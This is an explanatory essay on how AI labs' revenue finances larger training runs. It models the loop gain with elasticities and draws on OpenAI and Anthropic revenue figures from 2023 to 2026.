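# Deployment revenue and the financing of larger AI training runs

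## What is the loop between AI revenue and training compute?

AI companies sell access to their models and spend the proceeds, together with money from shareholders and lenders, on computing power, or "compute". They use some of that compute to train the next generation of models. If those models are better, customers buy more, and the companies can afford more compute. This is the revenue loop, and the sums involved have grown quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the industry's money. People in the field measure compute in arithmetic operations, chips, electrical capacity or dollars, depending on what they want to know.

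### From one model to the next

The loop is easiest to explain starting with a model that has just improved. The model may have become more capable, meaning that it can now sometimes do a harder task than before. For example, a coding model might now fix a very hard bug one time in five. Or it may have become more reliable, meaning that it gives correct and predictable results more consistently over repeated attempts and small changes in the task. A reliable coding model might fix an ordinary bug 99 times in 100, however the programmer words the request.

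Both kinds of improvement can lead people to use a model more. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, argued in the company's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that customers should look at the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, human oversight and errors. By that measure, an expensive model that gets the job right can cost less overall than a cheaper one that needs several attempts.

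More use usually brings more revenue, but how much depends on the contract and the price. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by the amount they consume. Its source is the company's S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public. Extra use by those businesses brings extra revenue almost by definition, whereas a subscriber on a flat monthly fee who doubles their use pays nothing more and costs more to serve. Price cuts also reduce the revenue from a given amount of use. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one of its models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent, so customers would have to buy five times as much of it to bring in the same money.

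The company then spends money on compute, but only part of that compute goes into the next model. Training compute, in the narrow sense, goes into the final run that produces a released model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Experimental compute goes into research and trial runs whose results aren't released. A lab might train two small models for a few days on different mixtures of data to decide which mixture to use in the final run. Inference compute runs finished models for users. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn.

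AI labs earn money from inference and spend it on training and experiments, hoping to earn more later. All of this work needs chips, so a lab that is short of them has to choose between serving current customers and building the model it will sell next year.

A better-trained model also does not always lead to more revenue. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains matched what researchers expect from added compute. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that more scaling (training with more compute, usually on larger models and more data) may not bring a proportionate economic return. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that claims about a model's capability and its sales need separate evidence.

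Other feedback loops run alongside the revenue loop without directly involving money. Labs learn from users' behaviour where their products fail. Models also help engineers improve the software that serves models. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to cut its serving costs by 20 per cent. Savings of this kind do leave more money to spend.

### Who owns the machines

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A hyperscaler is one of the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that build most of the world's data centres. Anthropic is a lab that rents most of its compute, Amazon mainly rents compute to others, and Google is both a lab and a hyperscaler. This makes Google's loop hard to observe. Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have are wide because nobody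 outside knows how the parent companies divide their chips between their own labs, cloud customers and other AI products. A parent with other profitable businesses can also pay for a training run even if its models don't sell, so its training budget should depend less on AI revenue than an independent lab's does.

The same split decides where the spending appears in the accounts. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. According to estimates in Epoch AI's collection, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion of capex up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. A lab that rents has almost no capex but very large operating costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capex for the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, while its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second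 quarter alone. Capex therefore understates the company's spending on compute by more than a factor of ten. The division between renting and owning is starting to shift, since Tully also reports that Anthropic now buys the chips for some data centres that others operate.

When a lab rents a data centre, the loop also depends on whoever builds it. The builder usually has to commit years before the lab can rent it, and has to believe that the lab will still be paying when the building is finished.

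### The cash channel and the confidence channel

A lab's revenue can help it get compute in two ways. In the cash channel, the lab pays its compute bills from its sales. In the confidence channel, investors, lenders or suppliers provide their own money because they see or expect those sales. OpenAI makes much the same distinction, listing product revenue separately from private capital and commercial partnerships as supports for its growth.

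Each of the two channels has its own measure of revenue, and people often confuse the two measures. Earned revenue is what a company took in over a stated period. A run rate is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, or roughly $750 million a month. Its earned revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary on the prospectus. Both figures are correct. They differ so much because the company grew so fast that its sales were much higher at the end of the year than at the start. Anthropic had to pay its 2025 bills from the $4.6 billion or from outside funding, while an investor valuing the company in December would look at the $9 billion and how fast it was rising.

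Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 give a first impression of how the channels compare. On Parekh's reading of the filing, operations produced $3.9 billion in cash and financing brought in $110.8 billion. That ratio, about 28 to 1, overstates financing's share of compute spending for two reasons. First, Anthropic rents its compute, so the $3.9 billion is what was left after it had paid most of its compute bill, and the figure leaves out much of the compute that revenue paid for. Second, much of the new capital had not yet bought any compute, and the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Unspent cash still helps Anthropic obtain compute, because providers prefer to sign long leases with a customer that can clearly pay.

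The confidence channel can also operate before sales arrive, and in principle without any. Lenders and shareholders act on what they expect a lab to earn, and past revenue is only one piece of evidence about that. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for that buildout, much of it arranged in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply. Lenders were therefore committing several times a year's revenue based on expected sales. They also had some protection from Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips and agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. This arrangement is known as vendor-supported financing.

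A supplier can go further and provide the capital itself. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* describes criticism of Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI. Critics objected that Nvidia would be funding a customer that then spends the money on Nvidia's chips, which makes the purchase look like ordinary demand. The article adds that the AI companies have real products and sales, unlike much of what telecom suppliers financed in the late 1990s. But it is hard to tell how much of the supplier's investment reflects confidence in the lab's revenue and how much reflects a wish to sell chips.

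Investor confidence can only postpone a company's need for cash. The company doesn't have to repay shareholders if they lose their investment, but it must pay its leases and loans on fixed dates. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of it payable whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company wrote in its prospectus, in a passage quoted by Kahn.

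Sales also affect investors' confidence by giving them evidence of what AI products can earn. Epoch AI has argued that, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake and uncertain returns, investors will fund one round, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. Larger projects take longer to reach the market, so investors have to rely on expectations for longer before they see new sales results.

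Even a well-funded lab is limited by the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world as a whole because most AI compute still belongs to other users. Epoch AI points out that the room to grow this way could run out within a few years, after which a lab's growth would depend more directly on how fast the industry can produce compute.

### Who has stated the idea

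OpenAI's management has described the loop most often. In January 2026, Friar (2026) called it a flywheel in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Compute leads to research and stronger models, these lead to better products and wider adoption, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." As evidence, she noted that OpenAI's compute grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, while its annualized revenue grew tenfold. She infers that compute limited revenue, and says that more compute would have brought in customers faster. The figures fit the opposite explanation about as well, that revenue and the capital raised on the strength of it limited how much compute OpenAI could obtain. Three yearly figures can't show which explanation is right, and in a loop both may be.

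Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a related claim in *Abundant Intelligence*, a post that Chat GPT Is Eating the World covered on 23 September 2025. "Increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue," he wrote. This describes only one direction of the loop, from compute to revenue, though people sometimes cite it as a statement of the whole loop. More compute can increase revenue by training a better model, which then sells, or by serving customers whose usage the lab would otherwise have had to limit. In the second case, revenue buys inference compute and inference compute brings in more revenue, but no model gets any better. A lab could grow a great deal this way, so it would be a mistake to count all of that growth as funding for training.

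The name "compute feedback loop" comes from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published in Epoch AI's August 2026 newsletter. In this loop, better AI brings in more revenue, which brings more compute, which brings better AI. You and Bye include the investments that revenue motivates, so the loop covers the confidence channel as well as the cash channel. Theirs is an opinion piece, and they mention the loop in passing, as one reason to watch the revenue figures closely. Still, they were not raising money for a data centre, whereas OpenAI's executives have an obvious interest in telling investors that spending on compute pays for itself.

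Bengio and colleagues consider how weak revenue could slow the growth of training compute. In February 2026, they observed that consumers' trust in AI was still low on average and that many businesses were struggling to adopt it, which made investments of hundreds of billions of dollars a bet on uncertain returns. If the revenue failed to appear, companies might sharply cut their spending on scaling. Training compute, which had been growing about fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly. Progress would depend more on better algorithms and would slow, perhaps severely, though it would not necessarily stop. This shortfall had not occurred by August, when You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But the spending that future revenue has to justify has also grown.

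### Why it concerns AI safety

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and much of their work aims to make models consistently do what people intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Customers want much of the same thing. Friar writes that OpenAI introduced its consumer subscriptions as people demanded "more capability and reliability", and Bengio and colleagues warn that malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. A researcher who finds a way to make models fail less often may therefore also improve a product. If the product sells better, the lab has more cash and more persuasive figures to show its investors, and some of the money may go into a larger training run. More capable models could then arrive sooner, leaving less time to work out how to make them safe. This raises the question of whether work that makes models dependable also speeds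 up capabilities, and by how much.

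## How strong must the links be for the loop to keep itself going?

Elasticity can measure the strength of links as different as training a model and persuading a lender. Economists define it as the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another while everything else stays the same. The elasticities of successive links multiply. Suppose 1 per cent more training compute adds 0.2 per cent to some measure of a model's capability, 1 per cent more capability adds 2.5 per cent to revenue, and 1 per cent more revenue adds 1 per cent to the next training budget. Then 1 per cent more compute now leads to 0.2 × 2.5 × 1 = 0.5 per cent more compute next time. This product is the loop gain, *g*. The effect of an initial change in compute dies away over successive rounds if *g* is below one and grows if *g* is above one.

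### A lab that rents its compute

Take a lab that rents everything, so that it has to pay for each training run from scratch. If this run uses an amount of compute *T*, the next one uses

$$T_{\text{next}} = k\,T^{\,g}$$

The factor *k* covers everything else that affects the size of the next run, such as chip prices, the share of revenue spent on training, and money from investors.

Now suppose chips become permanently cheaper, so that *k* is 1 per cent higher for every run, and let *g* be 0.5. The next run is 1 per cent larger than it would have been. The run after that is 1.5 per cent larger, with 1 per cent coming from the cheaper chips and half a per cent from the previous model, which was better and earned more. The following run is 1.75 per cent larger, and the gain approaches 2 per cent. The gains add up as 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − *g*) for any *g* below one. At *g*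 = 0.73 the final gain is about 3.7 per cent, but it takes longer to arrive and has reached only 2.9 per cent after five runs.

So a loop with a gain below one amplifies a push and then stops. If *k* stays constant, the lab's training runs settle at one size. They keep growing only if *k* does, but they then grow faster than *k*. With one run a year and *g* at 0.5, compute rises 21 per cent a year if *k* rises 10 per cent a year. The effect of a one-off windfall fades to nothing. If it adds 1 per cent to the next run, it adds 0.5 per cent to the one after and 0.25 per cent to the one after that.

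At a gain of exactly one, every run is *k* times the size of the last, and compute grows at a steady rate if *k* is above one. With a higher gain, the percentage growth speeds up if the lab starts above a certain size, but the lab shrinks if it starts below that size.

### What outside money changes

Suppose investors and lenders add two dollars for every dollar of revenue that the lab puts into training. This triples *k* and leaves *g* unchanged. If *g* is 0.5, the next run is three times as large as it would have been, the one after that is about five times as large, and compute eventually settles at nine times its old level. The outside funding speeds up growth while compute moves to this higher level, but it doesn't make the loop self-sustaining, although the first few runs could be mistaken for self-sustaining growth. If the lab later has to repay the money out of revenue, *k* falls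 again and some of the gain is lost.

This result depends on outside money staying in a constant ratio to revenue. Money that arrives regardless of revenue lowers *g*. If half of a lab's training budget is a fixed sum from a parent company, 1 per cent more revenue adds only 0.5 per cent to the budget, so *g* halves even though the lab can afford bigger runs. Investors raise *g* if they increase their funding more than in proportion to revenue. With a *g* of 0.73, the total budget would have to rise by about 1.37 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in revenue to bring *g* up to one. That could happen during a boom, but it couldn't last, because the ratio of funding to revenue can't rise forever.

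### A lab that owns its compute

Chips that a lab bought last year still work this year, so for an owner new spending adds to a stock, *S*:

$$S_{\text{next}} = (1-\delta)\,S + k\,S^{\,g}$$

Here *δ* is the fraction of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The dividing line is still *g* = 1, and below it a lasting 1 per cent rise in *k* still adds 1/(1 − *g*) per cent in the end. But the increase takes much longer for a lab that owns its chips. If a quarter of the chips go out of use each year and *g* is 0.5, the stock is only 0.25 per cent larger after one year and takes a little over five years to get halfway to the final 2 per cent, whereas the renting lab got halfway with its first run.

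If chips never wore out, the owner's compute would never level off. At *g* = 0.5 it would grow roughly with the square of time, so each doubling would take longer than the one before. The loop would still be too weak to keep itself going, but it would take many years of data to distinguish it from one that could.

When *g* is above one, reinvestment outruns depreciation only if the owner is large enough. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives this for capital in general. In its equations, runaway growth in capital occurs only if capital's exponent exceeds one and capital starts above a critical level.

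### Adding AI research to the loop

The loop described so far includes only the money that AI models earn, but the models also help to do AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combine both effects in one model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The economic part of their model is the revenue loop, with output in place of revenue. They ask when the two effects together produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress gets faster in percentage terms as the technology improves, without any growth in inputs from outside the system.

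Output here can mean either the GDP of a whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company, and the equations are the same for both. They can apply to a company because it can buy more chips as it grows without much effect on their price, whereas a whole economy has to produce them. Cunningham and colleagues regard the company-level effect as "self-evidently already occurring". The size of the elasticity depends heavily on which meaning is used. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, while AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year. They also mention a variant in which output is a lab's whole budget, including money raised from investors, which would put the confidence channel inside the loop.

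Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}}_{\text{AI research}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D})}_{\text{training compute and data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\;\varepsilon_{Y,C}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\,(\varepsilon_{\dot A,E}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,K})}_{\text{research compute}} \;>\; 1$$

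Each *ε* is an elasticity. Its first subscript is the quantity that responds, and its second is the quantity that changes. *C* is capability, *Y* is output or revenue, *T* is training compute, and *D* is data. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much compute to train an equally capable model, and *A* with a dot is the rate at which it improves. *E* is experimental compute, and *K* is inference compute for AI systems that do research.

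The AI research part of the loop involves no customers. Better models help people find better algorithms, which in turn make better models. The divisor accounts for how past discoveries affect the next one. In most industries, ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. The more this is true of AI, the larger the divisor and the weaker this part of the loop.

The part for training compute and data is the revenue loop. It multiplies the response of revenue to capability by the response of capability to training compute, and does the same for data, which a richer lab can also buy. Without data, this is the *g* of the simple version. If this part alone were above one, capabilities would accelerate without any new algorithms, just because the lab kept buying more of the same chips.

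Revenue pays for research compute, which labs use to run experiments and AI agents that work on research. These speed up the discovery of algorithms, and the resulting models earn more revenue. A lab that spends every extra dollar on experiments and nothing on larger final runs would still be running this loop.

Several loops that are each too weak to keep themselves going can do so together, because their values add up. For example, values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 would be enough. The sum also relies on an assumption from Robert Solow's model of economic growth, in which an economy invests a constant share of its income. For a lab, this means that 1 per cent more revenue raises the amount of compute it adds each year by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues assume this link rather than estimating it. The link would be weaker for a lab that had to spend a growing share of its revenue on serving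 customers.

### The theory behind the condition

The condition is a special case of the more general theory in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, progress or automation in one kind of research, such as software or chip design, makes other kinds more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

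With so many paths, the elasticities have to be arranged in a matrix instead of multiplied into a single product. Each entry gives the effect of one stock (training compute, say) on the growth of another. If one stock gets a small push, the effects travel around the network repeatedly and eventually settle into fixed proportions. Each further pass then multiplies all of them by the same factor, called the dominant eigenvalue, which must exceed one for the loop to keep itself going. When there is only one stock and it feeds only itself, this factor is *g*.

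These numbers are for the whole economy. In the simplest version of the model, automating 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in ordinary production, because returns to chip research have diminished more slowly than elsewhere. Chip research also matters for the revenue loop. In the loop's simple version, cheaper chips come from outside the loop and are part of *k*. If AI companies' models or purchases speed up chip research, some of the drop in chip prices is a response to the loop and belongs in *g*.

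The 13 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it depends on there being no bottlenecks from tasks that only humans can do. With such bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less, and the loops would weaken unless automation kept spreading quickly to new tasks. A gain above one also doesn't mean that the loop turns fast. According to the column, an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to show anything dramatic.

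### The part with numbers

Cunningham and colleagues quantify only AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one figure. Across past models, 1 per cent more training compute was associated with a score about 0.065 points higher, and they assume that 1 per cent better algorithms would have the same effect. They also assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields 1 per cent better algorithms, since both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

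For a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms to bring about another 1 per cent, the 0.065 points must raise research productivity by 1 per cent, so the threshold is about 15 per cent per point. The estimate of the actual value is based on two Claude models 16 points apart. When the older one came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold.

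The authors think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure below 9 per cent. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and the benefit per point was probably rising during that time, so the latest points may have been worth more. In a note for the evaluation group METR (2026) about an earlier version of the paper, two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

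Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops uncalibrated, partly for simplicity and partly because they expected these loops to be slower. That expectation is reasonable, since a lab can adopt a better algorithm in weeks but may wait years for a data centre. But leaving them uncalibrated limits what the comparison of 9 with 15 can establish. At 9 per cent per point, the AI research part comes to about 0.6 (0.065 × 9), so the economic loops would have to supply only about another 0.4 to bring the sum to one. Cunningham and colleagues list estimating the full condition as future work.

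### A rough figure for the revenue loop

Growth rates give a crude estimate of *g*. Lab revenue has grown about threefold a year and training compute between four- and fivefold, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Suppose that the growth in compute caused all of the growth in revenue, and that training budgets rise in proportion to revenue. Then, taking 4.5 for compute,

$$g \approx \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 4.5} \approx 0.73$$

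Logarithms are the right way to compare the two growth rates because an elasticity relates percentage changes, and a year of growth compounds many small percentage changes. A delay between training a model and selling it would not change the result if both growth rates were steady.

The estimate is too high for these growth rates because it credits training compute with revenue that came from other sources, such as better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while compute grows 4.5-fold, a lab's latest run matches what the previous year's methods would achieve with 13.5 times the previous year's compute. Dividing ln 3 by ln 13.5 lowers *g* to 0.42 and the multiplier from 3.7 to 1.7. One estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, which would lower *g* to 0.29. This correction may be somewhat too large for the revenue loop as a whole, because revenue helps buy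 the experimental compute that labs use to find many of those algorithms.

Revenue also grows as existing models spread. A bank that finishes its security review this month and starts paying for a model released last spring adds to this year's revenue, but no new training run caused that increase. Nobody knows how much of the growth comes from this. If it were half, in logarithmic terms, the 0.42 would become 0.21.

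The periods don't match well either. Training compute has grown at about this rate since 2010, but for most of that time AI labs had hardly any models to sell, so revenue from the previous model can't have driven the growth in those years. The ratio also varies. On You and Bye's figures, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August. If training compute kept to its usual pace, the same calculation puts *g* above one for those months. Models may have become good enough for work they couldn't do before, or customers may have been catching up with what was already possible, and the growth rates would look the same in both cases.

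*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) starts instead from what customers will pay. It models a monopolist that chooses the size of its model and the amount of training data to maximise profit. Each customer starts to pay once the model's quality passes that customer's minimum. In the most favourable case within the paper's usual assumptions, the price customers will accept rises in proportion to quality. In that case, 1 per cent more training compute improves quality by about 0.15 per cent, which raises price and sales volume by about 0.15 per cent each. The equations therefore imply that revenue rises by about 0.3 per cent, setting aside the cost of serving customers. The increase is smaller if customers value each further improvement less. A lab in a close race might gain far more from a slightly better model, because it could take customers from rivals, which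 a monopolist does not have.

The monopolist in this model also never runs short of money. Even so, if its customers' interest in quality diminishes, its most profitable training budget could grow by up to about fourfold a year simply because chips and algorithms keep improving. We would therefore expect fast growth in both compute and revenue even if revenue financed nothing.

My best guess from these figures is that *g* is between 0.2 and 0.5 for training compute alone, but there is little evidence to rule out a value outside that range.

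## Do better and more widely used models bring in more revenue?

The weakest part of that estimate is the link from capability to revenue. AI labs' sales have grown extremely fast since 2023 while their models have kept improving, so the long trend fits almost any explanation of why customers pay more. Months when growth suddenly sped up or slowed down are better evidence.

### The record since 2023

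Run rates are the revenue measure that goes back furthest. In the table below, OpenAI's figures up to 2025 come from Friar's post of January 2026. Anthropic's come from InterCapital, an investment firm that compiled them from the company and the press. The figures for the summer of 2026 come from You and Bye.

| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | $0.09 billion |
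| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion |
| July and August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | – |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | – |

The two labs' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and reached $105 billion by August 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year, as You and Bye point out.

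Earned revenue is lower. Anthropic earned $4.6 billion in 2025, twelve times as much as in 2024. It then earned $4.8 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). The company's amended prospectus later put the third quarter at $17.0 billion.

OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish accounts. A person familiar with its finances told Bloomberg that its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. These figures imply second-quarter revenue of a little under $7 billion. The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's report as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

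### OpenAI's two run rates

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion, up more than 70 per cent since the start of July. In October the Financial Times cited documents for OpenAI's investors that put the run rate near $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

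The two figures count sales through partners differently, as Mills explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Anthropic's model, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

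Another explanation, from Wheatley, is that the higher number was a miscalculation. Either way, OpenAI's earned revenue supports the lower number. A run rate that rose 70 per cent during the quarter to $50 billion would have started near $29 billion and averaged about $40 billion, bringing in about $10 billion over the three months. The same growth to $70 billion would have brought in about $14 billion.

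Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that put the run rate at roughly $50 billion at the end of November. This meant the run rate had not grown for two months, though the headlines read in sequence could wrongly suggest that it had fallen from $70 billion.

Even the $50 billion figure is partly a forecast. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products. The company declined to explain its method to Forlini, who notes that firms sometimes extrapolate a run rate from a single day.

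The difference in accounting also affects any sum of the two labs' revenue, including the $105 billion. If a business that spends $100 on OpenAI's models through a cloud provider switches to Claude through the same provider and spends the same amount, OpenAI's reported revenue falls only by its share of the $100, while Anthropic's rises by the full $100. The combined total rises even though the business spends no more.

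### Progress and diffusion

You and Bye divide revenue growth into progress, where models get better, and diffusion, where more people use what models can already do. Revenue grows through progress when an insurer starts paying for a model because the model can now read claim forms accurately, and through diffusion when a bank starts paying for last spring's model because it has only now finished its security review.

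Diffusion usually follows an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again as fewer potential customers remain. You and Bye expect diffusion to slow significantly after a few years, whereas growth from better models can continue as long as they keep improving.

If models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue growth from progress would end almost at once, but You and Bye think revenue would "almost certainly" keep growing for some time from diffusion alone. They also expect that if capabilities and revenue both rise quickly for another year and the two labs pass $300 billion, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities freeze in August 2027.

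That forecast leaves out how a freeze would affect prices. A lab with the best model can now charge more for it because rivals need time to catch up. If the best model stopped getting better, they would catch up, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of serving customers. The number of users could keep rising for years while the labs' revenue rose slowly or fell.

Progress and diffusion are also hard to separate, because the bank couldn't have bought a model that nobody had trained. You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability starts its own S-curve or whether demand for frontier AI as a whole will level off. If each advance starts a new curve, a training run keeps producing revenue long after its model comes out, and comparing compute and sales within one year understates the run's effect on revenue. If overall demand levels off, some of today's growth is a one-time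 catch-up that later models won't repeat. Tracking sales of an unchanged model for several years would help answer the question, but labs replace their models every few months.

### The surge in coding

The best evidence that capability causes revenue is Anthropic's growth after it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which write and test software over many steps without constant supervision, crossed a critical threshold at about that time. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold over 2025, or about 1.7-fold a quarter on average, and then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. At its 2025 pace, the run rate would have reached about $32 billion by the end of July, but it instead reached $65 billion.

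The timing fits, and if anything the comparison is too cautious, because a company growing ninefold a year would normally slow down. But this is one event, and several things changed at once. Wheatley credits the many new models and the wide adoption of Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic built around its models. A good tool can increase sales of a model that would have sold poorly without it. It is also unclear whether customers were paying for models that could do harder tasks or for models that made fewer mistakes on ordinary ones.

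OpenAI's revenue had followed a similar pattern before. According to You and Bye, GPT-3 earned the company at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised revenue more than tenfold, to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. In both cases, revenue jumped when models became good enough for a new kind of product, and growth slowed once the first wave of customers had arrived. Revenue is therefore unlikely to respond to capability at a constant rate. Many small improvements may add almost no revenue, while the one that makes a model worth paying for may add a great deal, and an elasticity calculated over several years averages these effects.

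Some of Anthropic's new revenue would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. OpenAI's run rate rose from $6 billion to $20 billion in 2025. At that growth rate it would have reached about $37 billion by the middle of 2026, but it reached about $29 billion. If the $8 billion shortfall all went to Anthropic, it accounts for about a fifth of the $38 billion that Anthropic had added by late May. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full, and assuming they were in the same proportion as in September, raises this share to just under a third. Most of Anthropic's increase must have been new spending or money from outside the two labs.

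### The slowdown and the price cuts

Anthropic's revenue grew 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth within the third quarter looks weaker still. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, pointed out that a run rate of $65 billion in July implies sales of about $5.4 billion for that month. Subtracting that from the quarter's final total leaves $11.6 billion for August and September, or $5.8 billion a month, which is only 7 per cent more than in July. If sales had stayed at July's level, the quarter's revenue would still have been 40 per cent higher than the previous quarter's, so nearly all of the third quarter's growth had happened by July. This estimate is rough, because if the $65 billion run rate reflects only the last days of July,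 sales were lower that month and higher in the next two.

Blodget lists several possible causes: the summer season, too little capacity to serve customers, weaker demand, and customers moving some of their work to cheaper Chinese models. There had been complaints about cost since the spring. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant says one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. That would equal about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue for May, so the claim is hard to believe as stated, but the same article quotes an early Anthropic investor who saw companies beginning to notice how much they were spending.

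Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. Anthropic said that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent instead of 47. They would probably have bought less, so this may overestimate the effect.

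A better model didn't bring an immediate recovery either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which improved on coding and multi-step office work, on 1 September and left its base price unchanged, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If Blodget's arithmetic is roughly right, September's sales can't have risen much. Fable 5.1 evidently didn't set off an immediate surge like the one after Opus 4.5, though large companies may take longer than a month to respond to a release.

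Meanwhile, OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled between the start of July and late September. The Bloomberg report credits competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. The price cuts were partly aimed at Anthropic. The State of AI's *OpenAI Is Weighing Drastic Price Cuts to Poach Anthropic's Users* (2026) recounts a June Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering deep cuts to win Anthropic's customers and because it expected Anthropic to cut its own prices. OpenAI then cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent in July.

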